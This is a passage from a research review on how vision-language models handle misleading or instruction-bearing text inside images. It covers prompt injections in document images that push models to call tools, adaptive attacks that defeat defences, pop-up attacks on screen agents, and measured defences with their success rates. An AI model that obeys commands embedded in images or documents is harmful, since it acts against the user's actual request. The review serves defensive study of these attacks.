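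They describe the result with an additive model of the log-odds. The log-odds, or logit, of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)). It is zero at 50% and rises without limit as p approaches 100%. The model is

logit P(image's answer) = a × log τ − b × π + c

τ is the clarity of the image, π is the strength of the VLM's expectation, and a, b and c are numbers the researchers fitted separately for each VLM. They set τ = 1 / (1 + σ²) for blur that spreads each point over roughly σ pixels, so a sharp image has τ = 1 and log τ = 0. They measured π by asking the question without the image and recording how strongly the VLM preferred the expected answer.

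For LLaVA-1.5-7B, a is 0.31. Suppose the model gives the image's answer 73% of the time when the picture is sharp. A blur of σ = 4 makes τ = 1/17 and log τ = −2.83, which lowers the log-odds by 0.31 × 2.83 ≈ 0.88. The odds fall from about 2.7 to 1.1, and the probability falls from 73% to about 53%.

"Additive" means that this blur lowers the log-odds by the same amount whether the expectation is weak or strong. Letting the two interact did not improve predictions on new images. Clarity had a positive effect for all 11 models and for GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. But clarity and expectation together explained only 3 to 10% of the variation in the open models' answers (measured as deviance). The formula therefore describes two general tendencies and can't predict what a model will say about a given picture.

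The blur must also remain after the model resizes the picture. For three models that shrink every picture to a small fixed size, blurring the original had almost no effect, because the shrinking removed most of the difference between the blurred and sharp versions. Blurring the picture at the size the models receive did have a clear effect.

Vankadaru and DuTell then edited only the unexpected object. Blurring it lowered the preference for the image's answer by 0.59 to 1.91 in log-odds, depending on the model. Removing the colour from an area of the same size elsewhere changed the preference by at most 0.13. Shrinking the object to half its size lowered the preference by 0.60 to 1.08 in the four models they tested.

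Making an already recognisable object more prominent did not make the models more likely to give the image's answer, which suggests that salience doesn't matter beyond recognisability. Enlarging the object to 1.5 times its size did not increase the preference for the image's answer in any of the three models tested, and slightly reduced it. The researchers had predicted that sharpening the object or raising its contrast would help, but neither did in any of nine models. Cropping the picture so that the object filled it made eight of the nine less likely to give the image's answer. Improving the object helped only when it had been degraded. In heavily blurred pictures, restoring only the object raised the share of answers that matched the image by 10 to 35 percentage points.

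This result is consistent with an explanation based on legibility alone. Making the eagle clearer adds nothing once the model can recognise it, just as we would expect for text the model can already read.

### Why text may differ from objects

Text in an image can behave differently from an object such as an eagle for several reasons. Enlarging text can change the role it seems to play, as when a footnote starts to look like a heading, while an enlarged eagle is still an eagle. The eagle is also evidence about the scene that the model only has to report, but to follow a command, the model must treat the text as something to act on. Chen and colleagues suggest that VLMs may get less training in following instructions from images than from typed prompts, and may therefore read such text as data. If so, making the text look more like an instruction could matter even if the model had already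 read every word.

Printed text also tends to become unreadable suddenly. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, gave four small open models an image and a typed passage that supported different answers. When the image was a scanned document, a two-pixel blur was enough to switch Qwen3.5-4B from the image's answer to the passage's. The change was more gradual for photographs, where much of the evidence is in larger shapes.

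Barua and colleagues' formula helps to state the disagreement between legibility and salience more exactly. They measured how much each source shifts the log-odds on its own, then predicted the model's preference when it sees both:

preference for the passage's answer = β_T × e_T + β_V × e_V + π₀

The evidence from the passage is e_T and the evidence from the image is e_V, which is negative if the image favours its own answer. The weights β_T and β_V are fixed for each VLM and type of image, and π₀ is the preference without either source. Suppose that the passage contributes 4, the image contributes −2, and π₀ is zero. A VLM that weights the passage by 0.8 and the image by 1.2 gets

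0.8 × 4 + 1.2 × (−2) = 0.8

which is a 69% chance of choosing the passage's answer. It follows the text even though it gives more weight to images, because the text's evidence is stronger.

If blur matters only through legibility, it should reduce the evidence from a source without changing the source's weight. Barua and colleagues' results support this. With fixed weights, the formula explained 80 to 86% of the variation for three of the VLMs and 69% for Gemma 3, including on combinations of blurred images and corrupted passages not used to set the weights. If salience mattered separately, prominent text would have more influence in a conflict than its effect as the only source would predict. This experiment can't show whether it does, because the text was in the prompt and always looked the same.

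The task matters too. *Which Source Wins?* (2026) describes similar conflicts between typed text and images. When the two sources were different arithmetic problems, five of six models moved away from degraded text more than from degraded images. When the sources were a report and a chart, all six models, plus GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, moved away from degraded images more than from degraded text. A model's reaction to hard-to-read text in one task may therefore not carry over to another.

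### Commands in documents

When embedded text competes with a user's request, the effect of standing out differs between models. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed an almost invisible line at the top of a document about twice as often as black text on the left. Salience can't easily explain this, because the black text stood out more. A likelier explanation is that a line at the top seems more authoritative, unless moving the text also changed its size or layout.

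Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 followed embedded instructions less often when the text was faint or small, which could be because it was harder to read or because it stood out less. Their results for position are some evidence against salience, since dark text in the centre of the page had much less effect than a dark line at the top.

The best evidence that a command's salience matters beyond its legibility still comes from Qwen2.5-VL-72B. In the 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues, it obeyed faint text much less often, although most of the models tested could copy such text when asked. For GPT-4o, the same study suggests that the command's content matters, since changing only the word it demanded almost eliminated the model's obedience.

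## Does degrading or transcribing the text before the model sees it help?

Blurring an image, or giving the model a marked transcript of its text, can make embedded instructions work much less often, though the most effective defence differs between models. The published figures probably overstate the protection, because the researchers didn't adapt the embedded text to the defences. Blurring also makes the text the user wants harder to read.

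### Seven defences on the same images

In September 2026, Chen and colleagues from UC Berkeley and Meta tested seven simple defences on their document images, which contain added text meant to make a model call a software tool.

Two of the defences degrade the image. JPEG compression divides it into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and stores the fine detail in each block less precisely than the broad shading. At low quality, this leaves smudges around sharp edges, such as those of letters. The other defence halves the image's width and height, then enlarges it to its original size, which blurs together the finest strokes and gaps in the letters.

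Three defences used optical character recognition (OCR), which turns pictured text into typed text. In all three, GPT-5-mini transcribed each image, and the main model received the transcript along with the original image. In the first, GPT-5-mini left out anything it classified as an injected instruction. The second added a notice telling the main model to ignore instructions that appeared only in the image. In the third, GPT-5-mini transcribed everything, and a line before and after the transcript marked it as untrusted data.

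The last two defences change only the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. One prompt told the model to treat text in images as data, and the other to call a tool only if the user's current message asked for it. These are the attack success rates:

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
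| Downsampling and restoring | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Filtered transcript | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| Filtered transcript with notice | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Full transcript marked as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |
| Prompt: image text is data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Prompt: tools only on user's request | 46% | 8% | 18% |

The marked transcript did best overall, averaging 11% across the three models, compared with 60% without a defence. But downsampling worked far better on GPT-5.5. That model hardly responded to the prompts, while Claude and Gemini responded to them more than to either kind of degradation. A defence chosen by testing one model could therefore work poorly on another.

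The main model still had the original image, and the transcript repeated the command in typed form, so the marked transcript can't have worked by hiding the embedded text. The warnings probably account for much of the effect. Filtering alone left Gemini at 46%, and adding the notice brought it down to 16%. Chen and colleagues didn't test a full transcript without the markers, so the table doesn't isolate the transcript's contribution. The closest comparison is the prompt that described image text as data, which was somewhat less effective than the marked transcript on all three models.

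### Why the figures may flatter the defences

Chen and colleagues searched for embedded text that worked on the undefended models, but they didn't repeat the search with the defences in place. In their results, text reused from earlier successes worked on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 only 6% of the time, but searching separately for each document raised both rates to 47%. An attacker who could test against downsampling might also raise GPT-5.5's 4% rate.

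Text that researchers have tuned to one document and question can also fail when the document and question change. When Chen and colleagues moved the embedded text to a different document with a different question, with no defence, its success rate fell from 47% to 30% on GPT-5.5 and from 85% to 56% on Gemini. The comparison with degraded images is rough because a new document is a bigger change than a blurred copy of the old one. Still, JPEG compression (65%) and downsampling (57%) reduced Gemini's rate no further than the move did. GPT-5.5's drop to 4% is much too large to explain by this sensitivity to change.

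*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) tested a related defence, which turns untrusted typed text into images before an agent reads it. With a fixed set of attacks, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 never carried out an attacker's goal from the images. After attacks were adapted to the defence through automated search and 144 hours of work by human experts, at least one succeeded on 16.7% of tasks for GPT-5.5 and 11.9% for Claude. The second test covered only banking tasks, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the zero rate against fixed attacks was clearly not a reliable guide to how the defence would perform against adapted ones.

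### Transcription can give a command more weight

That defence turns typed text into an image, the opposite of OCR, and it works because models tend to follow typed instructions more readily than pictured ones. Zhang and colleagues gave six models two conflicting harmless instructions, one typed and one in an image. Each model was between two and 300 times as likely to follow the typed one. The models nearly always followed the image's instruction when it was the only one, so they could evidently read it.

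Transcribing an image may make a model obey a command it would otherwise have ignored. Liu, Xu and colleagues tested this in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (November 2026) by giving Qwen3-VL-8B the same documents as page images, OCR transcripts and the original typed text. The documents contained commands to add a marker to the answer or to put the answer in a set format. The model obeyed 1.1% of the time with page images, 41.8% with transcripts and 71.0% with the original text. Recognition errors in the transcripts mainly stopped it from reproducing the marker exactly.

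The system prompt in this experiment already instructed Qwen to treat the document as untrusted, so a warning does not reliably stop a model from giving typed text extra weight. Warnings may work better on the larger models that Chen and colleagues tested. The prompts for those models also included warnings immediately before and after the transcript, which may have helped.

Images aren't reliably safer either. When page images contained a command to replace the whole answer with a fixed phrase, Qwen obeyed 78% of the time.

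### Changing what the text says

A defence can also edit selected text and leave the rest of the image alone. Lu, Yin and Huang (2026), in *QuISE*, describe a system from August 2026 that replaces text that might sway the answer with words unrelated to the question. It works as follows:

1. The model lists the text it can read in the image, and an OCR program locates each piece.
2. The model selects every piece of text that might affect its answer to the user's question.
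3. The system makes two copies of the image and replaces the selected text with different irrelevant words in each.
4. If the model gives the same valid answer for both copies, the system uses that answer. Otherwise, it keeps the answer to the original image.

If the image shows a clock with a sticky note reading "taxi", the notes in the copies might read "theory" and "method" instead. If the model outputs "clock" for both copies, the system accepts that answer.

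Lu and colleagues tested QuISE on 8,558 images containing misleading text. These are the overall accuracies:

| Model | Attacked images | With QuISE | Attack-induced errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.8% | 78.0% | 73.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 43.8% | 73.3% | 75.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 33.2% | 63.4% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7% | 85.8% | 67.9% |

QuISE turned only 0.5 to 1.1% of the correct answers on attacked images into wrong ones. Most of the gain came from a set of images with especially effective misleading text, where Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy rose from 17.1% to 63.7%. Its accuracy on real sticky-note photographs rose from 89.7% to 98.6%.

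QuISE lowers scores on clean images when the question is about the text. Lu and colleagues tested this with 500 questions each from TextVQA and ST-VQA, which ask about text such as shop signs and labels. Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept 80.5% of its undefended score with QuISE. Falling back to the original answer prevents a larger loss, since a version with only one edited copy and no comparison kept 40.5%. Deleting the selected text instead of replacing it protected the three open models slightly better, by 0.9 to 2.5 points of accuracy, but they kept 37 to 42 points less of their score on questions about text in clean images.

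The remaining loss probably arises when the model makes the same wrong guess from both copies. For example, if QuISE erases the number on a speed limit sign, the model may guess the same likely limit from the road both times.

Whether a loss of about a fifth is acceptable depends on how common attacks are. Suppose that a model scores 80 out of 100 on clean text questions. QuISE would then cost it about 16 points on each clean image and, going by Qwen's overall result, gain it about 31 on each attacked one. With f as the share of images that are attacked, the defence breaks even when

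31 × f = 16 × (1 − f)

which gives f ≈ 0.34. If one image in a hundred is attacked, QuISE causes many more errors than it prevents. It could still be worthwhile if a successful attack does far more harm than an ordinary mistake. The calculation also assumes that every question is about text. On questions about aircraft, food and ordinary objects that required no reading, QuISE caused no loss of accuracy.

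QuISE may fail on the invoice with a hidden command. The user wants the total, so both the total and the command might affect the answer, and the model should select both for replacement. Without the total, the two copies are unlikely to produce the same valid answer, so QuISE falls back on the answer to the original image, which the command may have changed. This fallback protects ordinary reading, but here it would let the attack through. Lu and colleagues tested misleading text rather than commands of this kind, so their gains may not carry over to documents.

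### What the user loses

In driving and document work, people often use the model to read text they need. With the camera in the earlier example, a model could read a clean road sign from about 27 metres. Halving the resolution cuts that distance to about 13 metres, and enlarging the image again doesn't restore the lost detail.

Chen and colleagues report only attack success in their table of defences, not whether the models still answered the questions about the documents. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (Cheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) gives some idea of how much accuracy such defences might sacrifice. It tested six models on questions that required reading, using images damaged in 18 ways. The models lost an average of 46% of their accuracy with pixelation, which shrinks an image and enlarges it again in coarse blocks. They lost 27% with defocus blur and only 4% with lower contrast. This pixelation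 was harsher than Chen and colleagues' halving of the resolution, so their defence should reduce accuracy less.

Liu and colleagues found that smaller type and coarser page images made Qwen less likely to follow embedded commands, but its question-answering score also fell from 48.7 to 42.2 at the coarsest setting. Lowering the resolution can't make a command unreadable while keeping the contract clause beside it readable if both are in the same type.

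Downsampling can even make text readable to models, which could read the softly shaded phrases only in small images. İncidelen and colleagues suggest that stamps and watermarks in real documents might cause similar problems.

Transcripts avoid blurring the wanted text, but replacing the image with one can reduce accuracy. In the study by Cheng, Wu and Chang, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 60.6% to 52.9% on documents, receipts, signs and similar material when it received a transcript instead of the image. On charts, tables and geometry diagrams, it fell from 49.7% to 26.4%. A list of the numbers on a chart leaves out which bar each number belongs to.

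OCR can help when an image is already blurred, if the OCR system is trained on blurred text. Vatsi, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OCR Accuracy*, tested Qwen2-VL-2B, a small and fairly old model, on heavily blurred signs, packaging and documents. The model answered 38.0% of questions correctly from the image, 57.5% with transcripts from an OCR system trained on blurred text, and 28.0% with transcripts from the same system before that training.

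Developers face the same choice when they modify the model itself. *Dyslexify* (2025) turns off parts of CLIP that carry information about text, which makes CLIP worse at recognizing text.

### Legibility or salience?

Downsampling and restoring an image changes little besides the legibility of its text. The embedded line keeps its size, position and wording, and stays about as prominent, though blur makes thin strokes somewhat paler. GPT-5.5's drop from 47% to 4% is therefore good evidence that legibility matters for that model. Claude's drop to 25% is weaker evidence of the same effect, because moving the text to a new document might have caused some of the drop.

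The comparison with small type suggests that blur itself affects GPT-5.5. After downsampling, Claude obeyed about as often as it did with clean 16-pixel type, while GPT-5.5 obeyed about as rarely as it did with clean 8-pixel type. If only the remaining detail mattered, downsampling should have matched clean type of about the same size for both models, unless their services resize images differently.

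Lu and colleagues come closer to testing salience. They took 600 images with misleading text and edited only that text. Some edits kept the words but blurred them, made them paler, halved their size, rotated them slightly or changed their font. Others changed or removed the meaning, for example by substituting a neutral word or random letters. Averaged over Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-8B, accuracy was 88.9% on the images without added text, 57.1% with the original misleading text, 64.6% after edits to appearance and 86.6% after edits to meaning.

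Changing the text's appearance therefore recovered about a quarter of the lost accuracy, while changing its meaning recovered more than nine-tenths. Halving the text and making it paler should have made it less prominent, so salience seems to have had at most a modest influence here. But the changes in contrast were mild, and two of the edits to meaning erased the text altogether, which also removed its prominence. A comparison limited to neutral words in the same type would better isolate the effect of meaning.

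Models also don't always follow commands they can read. GPT-5-nano correctly transcribed more than half of the commands to add a marker or change the format in Liu and colleagues' page images, but obeyed none of them. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite always obeyed when the user allowed it to follow the document's instructions, but rarely did when the user forbade it. The pages were identical in both cases, so neither legibility nor salience can explain the difference.

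Zhang and colleagues instead varied the surroundings, placing the same untrusted text on a plain white page or inside a mock page of search results with a logo and search box. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.6-plus, the attack success rate was 6 to 8 points lower on the search page. The logo and search box may have competed with the text for attention, or they may have made it look less like an instruction and more like content to read. Putting the same logo and box on a page that looks like a notice to the reader would help distinguish these explanations.

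## Does recalibrating the model's attention reduce susceptibility?

In CLIP, switching off a few attention heads recovers most of the accuracy lost to misleading labels. Similar changes to the vision encoders of full VLMs recover at most two percentage points. Most of these methods weaken the influence of all text, however prominent it is. Only one of the studies below used text containing instructions for the model.

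### How a head passes on information

CLIP's vision encoder adds one token, the *CLS token*, to the patches of an image. This token doesn't correspond to any part of the picture. As Joseph, Suresh and colleagues explain in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025), the encoder uses it as the output, so anything CLIP compares with a caption has to reach this token.

Information reaches it through attention heads, several of which work in parallel in each layer. To update token i, a head first scores every token j:

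score(i, j) = (q_i · k_j) / √d

The query q_i and the key k_j are lists of d numbers that the head computes from the two tokens. The head then turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1:

A(i, j) = e^score(i, j) / Σ_m e^score(i, m)

Finally, it adds up the tokens' value vectors v_j, which it also computes from the tokens, in proportion to these weights:

output(i) = Σ_j A(i, j) × v_j

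Suppose the CLS token's scores are 0 for itself, 1 for a patch showing a clock and 3 for a patch showing a note that reads "taxi". The weights are then about 4%, 11% and 84%, so most of this head's output comes from the note. The note's value vector determines what the note contributes. If that vector held only the colour of the paper, the word would have no effect through this head.

### Finding the heads that carry text

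*Dyslexify* first locates text information in five CLIP models. It uses photographs from 100 categories, each with the name of a wrong category printed at a random place. At every layer, it trains two *linear probes*, simple classifiers that use only the CLS token. One predicts the object and the other predicts the printed word.

The object became gradually easier to predict from layer to layer. The word was hard to predict in the first half of the network, but accuracy then rose sharply and exceeded 99% at the last layer. Both probes became more accurate after attention and usually slightly less accurate after the MLP, a small network that is the other main part of each layer. This suggests that attention heads carry information about the text to the CLS token. However, the probes show only that the information is present, not that CLIP uses it.

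Next, the researchers scored each head by printing text across the bottom two rows of patches in 10,000 photographs and measuring how much of the CLS token's attention to the image fell on those rows. On a 14-by-14 grid, a head that spread its attention evenly would score 28/196, or 0.14. Most heads gave the text no extra attention, but a few in the second half of the network scored far above the average.

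They then worked down the ranking, switching off one head at a time. A head stayed off if switching it off improved accuracy on the mislabelled photographs. The search ended when accuracy on clean photographs had fallen by one percentage point, or when ten heads in a row had produced no improvement. A head that is off contributes nothing to the CLS token but still passes information between patches. The search left 8 of 144 heads off in the smallest model and at most 10% in any model.

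The table gives the results. For the blurred-text column, a program found and blurred the words in the images, without changing the model. The last column shows how often each model, given a picture of a word, picked that word from a short list, before and after the heads were removed.

| CLIP model | Clean photographs | Misleading word | Heads off | Text blurred | Word reading, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
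| ViT-B | 74.4% | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% | 55.5% → 25.0% |
| ViT-L | 79.8% | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% | 65.8% → 35.5% |
| ViT-H | 83.7% | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% | 63.5% → 51.3% |
| ViT-G | 83.2% | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% | 65.1% → 51.4% |
| ViT-bigG | 85.1% | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% | 74.8% → 54.5% |

Switching off the heads recovered 60 to 73% of the lost accuracy and changed accuracy on clean photographs by less than a point. On photographs of real sticky notes, the gains ranged from 9 to 31 points. Blurring the text worked better for every model and also had almost no effect on accuracy on clean photographs, but it requires running a text detector on every image. A model with the heads switched off needs no extra processing.

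The altered models are much worse at reading words. The researchers recommend them only where the danger from misleading text outweighs the value of reading, which rules out using them for invoices, road signs and most screens.

A further experiment shows that attention in these heads affects the answer. The researchers forced the CLS token to give a fixed share of its attention to itself, which left less for the patches. As this share increased, CLIP chose the printed word less often.

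### Does text in the training images matter?

*Dyslexify* also covers a CLIP model for diagnosing skin lesions. On one set of melanoma pictures, misleading text lowered its accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off attention heads raised it back to 81.4%.

The researchers compared this model with a similar one for X-rays. They report that a probe could predict a printed word more accurately from the X-ray model, perhaps because X-rays often carry markers such as "R". They infer from this that a model's vulnerability depends on the text in its training images.

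That may be right, but a comparison of two models is very little evidence. It doesn't measure how often words misled the X-ray model, and a heading in the paper's figure gives the opposite result for the probes. Training on many "R" markers could make a model better at encoding letters or teach it that letters have nothing to do with the diagnosis, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

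### Attention weight and what it carries

A head can have a high text score without passing on any text, because the score ignores the value vectors. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, a paper from July, use a measure that includes them. Let c_j be how strongly patch j's value vector expresses some concept, and let F be the average of c over all patches, weighted by attention. The effect on F of slightly raising the score of patch j is

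attribution(j) = A_j × (c_j − F)

Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to a border patch with c = 0.5, 30% to a text patch with c = 2 and 10% to a background patch with c = 0. Then F = 0.3 + 0.6 + 0 = 0.9, and the attributions are

border: 0.6 × (0.5 − 0.9) = −0.24

text: 0.3 × (2 − 0.9) = +0.33

background: 0.1 × (0 − 0.9) = −0.09

The border gets twice as much attention as the text, yet more attention to the border would weaken the concept.

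The method draws random directions in each head's output and tests them as concepts. Most have no particular meaning, but a head's output has few enough dimensions that some are likely to align with text. The researchers add text to known places in 1,280 unlabelled images and select the heads whose positive attributions fall on that text unusually often. This takes less than a minute per model.

In November, the same group replaced the random directions with learned ones (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*). They trained a small network to split each head's output into separate features, then looked at which images activated each feature most. The images for an object feature, such as one for mallards, resemble one another, while those for a text feature may be product labels, watermarks and book covers, which have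 little in common except writing. The method suppresses heads with many text features, and finds them without labels or added text.

These are average accuracies over five CLIP models. The last three columns are sets of typographic attacks, mostly with sticky notes:

| Method | Clean photographs | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
| *Dyslexify*, as published | 81.0% | 68.5% | 70.7% | 72.2% |
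| Random directions (July) | 81.0% | 71.7% | 78.7% | 74.7% |
| Learned features (November) | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
| Learned features, adaptive | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% |

All the methods clearly help, but the small differences in the Disentangling column mean little because the unaltered models scored about 51% in the two earlier papers and 45.6% in the November one.

The November paper's headline gain of 46.9 points comes from one model, ViT-H/14, on Disentangling, which has fewer than 200 photographs. The 95% interval runs from 39 to 54 points. The reported loss of up to one point is an average, and the largest model lost 3.3 points on clean photographs.

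The adaptive version mostly removes that cost. It records how large each selected head's contribution to the CLS token usually is on pictures without text, as a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. For a new picture, it suppresses the head only if

(size of contribution − μ) / σ > θ

For example, with μ = 2.0, σ = 0.5 and θ = 1, the head is switched off when its contribution exceeds 2.5. Switching it off only above the threshold reduced the largest model's loss from 3.3 points to 0.4, but accuracy on mislabelled pictures was usually somewhat lower than with constant suppression.

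In CLIP, it matters which heads are removed. For each model, Liu, Ye and colleagues also tried removing 20 random sets of late-layer heads, each as large as the selected set. On average, this changed accuracy on mislabelled pictures by between −5 and +8 points, depending on the model. Removing the selected heads raised accuracy by 13 to 23 points and beat the best random set for every model, although only by 0.2 points for the largest.

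Joseph and colleagues intervene more narrowly by suppressing individual text features and leaving the rest of a layer's activity in place. They report the best results in the middle layers. Suppressing only these features might spare more of a model's other abilities, but the features represent text in general, not unwanted text specifically.

### Much smaller gains in full VLMs

CLIP classifies a picture from the CLS token, but many VLMs send the patch tokens to the language model. Text can therefore reach the language model even when none of it reaches the CLS token. *Dyslexify* acknowledges this limit. Liu, Ye and colleagues tried to get around it by setting the selected heads' output to zero for every token.

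They tested this on RIO-Bench, which asks multiple-choice questions about images with misleading text. Here are the results on the easiest attacked images for three VLMs from 2025:

| Model | Clean images | Misleading text | Heads off | Heads off, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 94.8% | 50.7% | 51.7% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 95.1% | 74.2% | 76.3% | 76.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.4% | 63.9% | 63.8% | 63.9% |

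Gemma lost 1,395 correct answers out of 3,166 to the misleading text, and the adaptive method restored 48 of them, or about 3%. Gemma scored 51.8% with the same number of random heads removed from the same layers, slightly more than with the selected heads always removed. Removing the selected heads worked better than removing random ones only on the hardest images, 46.9% to 46.0%. The July method produced average gains of 0 to 1.7 points in seven VLMs. The paper describes these gains as substantial, which seems overstated.

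One likely reason is that these VLMs have been trained much more than CLIP to read text, so text information may be spread over many heads and patches. The language model also strongly affects the outcome, as it did for the LLaVA models in the sticky-note test.

### Rescaling layers to resist pop-ups

In *LaSM*, Yan, Gui and colleagues (2025) studied how agents that operate screens respond to pop-ups telling them to click "confirm". They added pop-ups in 12 styles to 200 screenshots. The styles combined three sizes, black or red type, and wording that was related or unrelated to the user's request. The agent succeeded if it chose to close the pop-up.

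The method multiplies the weights in a block of layers by a number slightly above 1. For Qwen2-VL-7B, this number is 1.1 and the block is layers 7 to 18 of 28. Multiplying both the query and the key weights by 1.1 multiplies the attention scores by about 1.21. In the example of the clock and the note, the scores 0, 1 and 3 become 0, 1.21 and 3.63, and the note's share of the attention grows from 84% to 90%. So the method sharpens whatever attention pattern those layers already have, rather than directing attention away from text. It also enlarges what those layers add to each token.

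These are the shares of pop-ups that the agents closed, averaged over the two kinds of wording:

| Pop-up | Qwen2-VL-7B | With rescaling | LLaVA-1.6-13B | With rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, black type | 20% | 66% | 62% | 79% |
| Small, red type | 23% | 66% | 60% | 78% |
| Medium, black type | 18% | 71% | 65% | 79% |
| Medium, red type | 17% | 69% | 69% | 84% |
| Large, black type | 11% | 64% | 63% | 77% |
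| Large, red type | 12% | 68% | 68% | 79% |

Red type made little difference. Qwen closed large pop-ups about half as often as small ones, but LLaVA closed them slightly more often. Yan and colleagues conclude that visual salience doesn't consistently predict whether an agent resists.

That conclusion fits the results, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of salience. Larger pop-ups also covered more of the screen, including the button the user wanted. And an agent that ignored a pop-up and carried on with its task counted as a failure, just like one that obeyed, so the scores wouldn't show whether large pop-ups were harder to ignore than small ones.

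The scoring also favours a model that closes everything. Every screenshot contained a pop-up, and the researchers chose the layers by how often the agent clicked the cross. A prompt that told Qwen to reason about the screen and close it if it held nothing useful averaged 94%, compared with 67% for rescaling alone.

In a more realistic test, one pop-up appeared at the top of the screen at a random step in each of 224 phone tasks. Rescaling raised the share of tasks that the agent OS-Atlas-Pro-7B completed from 19% to 30%. The share of pop-ups it closed rose more, from 20% to 42%, so it must have made new mistakes elsewhere in some tasks. Still, an agent that had only learned to close everything would have completed far fewer tasks.

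One of the failures looks like an effect of salience. The agent tended to follow a pop-up on a nearly blank screen, and Yan and colleagues suggest that this was because nothing else competed for its attention. But the agent also had nothing else to do on such a screen, which could also explain the result. Adding purely decorative shapes would show whether competition for attention is enough to make the agent less likely to follow the pop-up, or whether it needs an alternative action.

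### Attention can mislead the people who study it

The same researchers first compared Qwen's attention maps from trials in which it closed the pop-up with those from trials in which it made a mistake. The maps were almost identical up to layer 21 and then diverged until layer 26. But rescaling layers 21 to 26 made the agent perform worse, while rescaling layers 7 to 18 helped, even though the maps had shown no difference there. The later differences may have reflected an action that earlier layers had already determined.

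Attention alone does not explain the benefit of rescaling either. On an older set of pop-up screenshots, Qwen closed 8% of the pop-ups without a defence and 85% when the researchers rescaled both attention and the MLPs. It closed only 1% when they rescaled attention alone, and even fewer when they rescaled the MLPs alone.

More generally, attention maps are hard to interpret because tokens mix as they pass through the layers, as *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Adaptive Attention Calibration* (Fazli, Wei and Zhu, 2025) points out. By a late layer, the token at the position of the small print may contain information from all over the page, so attention to that position isn't necessarily attention to the small print. The safer test is to change the attention and see whether the answer changes, as *Dyslexify* does.

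### Calibration against hallucination

Researchers have mostly developed attention calibration for a different problem, hallucination, in which a VLM describes things that aren't in the picture. Fazli and colleagues studied two 2023 models, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. When they showed InstructBLIP a black image, fewer than 10% of the image tokens accounted for more than half of the image's influence on the answer. The model evidently gave more weight to some positions regardless of what they contained.

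Their method has two steps:

1. They record how much attention each image position receives when the picture is meaningless. For a real picture, they divide the attention at each position by this baseline and blend the result with the original attention. A position that gets three times as much attention as its neighbour for no reason loses some or all of that advantage.
2. If the model gives its most likely next word a probability p below 0.25, they multiply the attention scores of all image tokens by 1 × p + 1.5 × (1 − p). At p = 0.2, the factor is 1.4. This strengthens the image's influence when the model is unsure, at least where the scores are positive.

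The share of long descriptions containing a hallucination fell from 48% to 25% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 54% to 26% for InstructBLIP. On another test, the descriptions became about a fifth shorter, which leaves less room for errors, but the proportion of mentioned objects that weren't in the picture also fell.

The second step could do harm if applied unchanged to the invoice with a hidden command. The command really is in the image, so a model that relies more on the image may also rely more on the command. The first step could help only if the command happened to be in a favoured position.

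A version of attention recalibration for embedded instructions would have to distinguish text the user needs from text the model should read but not follow. On an invoice, both are ordinary print, so the method would have to take the user's request into account. It would also have to act on the language model, where the request and the image are combined, whereas the CLIP methods act on an encoder that doesn't receive the request.

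### Suppressing text is not correcting for salience

None of these methods corrects for how prominent text is. The adaptive method comes closest, because it responds to how strongly the text heads react. Liu, Ye and colleagues didn't measure whether bold text produces a stronger reaction than faint text. If bold text does, the method would suppress it but might not suppress faint text.

Ranking the text heads with scrambled letters gave nearly the same order as ranking them with real words (a correlation of 0.98 in ViT-B/16 and 0.79 in ViT-H/14), so the heads seem to detect writing whether or not it means anything. In ViT-B/16, a plain strip along the edge of the picture was almost as good as text for finding the heads that mattered, so some of that model's "text heads" may react to any border. In ViT-H/14, shapes without letters worked much less well than text.

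The method of Fazli and colleagues might correct for salience if its reference image, a black picture, were replaced with the same page showing neutral words in the suspect line's type and position. In an invented example, a bold command gets 8% of the attention and neutral bold words get 6%, while the same command in faint type gets 2% and neutral faint words get 1.5%. Dividing each command's share by its reference gives 1.33 in both cases, so the effect of boldness cancels out and the effect of the wording remains. The correction would work only if attention to the line caused the model to obey it.

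Even a perfect correction of this kind might not make a model safer. Qwen2.5-VL-72B obeyed faint instructions about half as often as fully opaque ones. If it obeyed both at the average of those two rates, opacity would no longer affect how often it obeyed, but the model would be as susceptible overall as before and easier to mislead with faint text that a person might overlook.

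## Would training data matched for salience reduce susceptibility?

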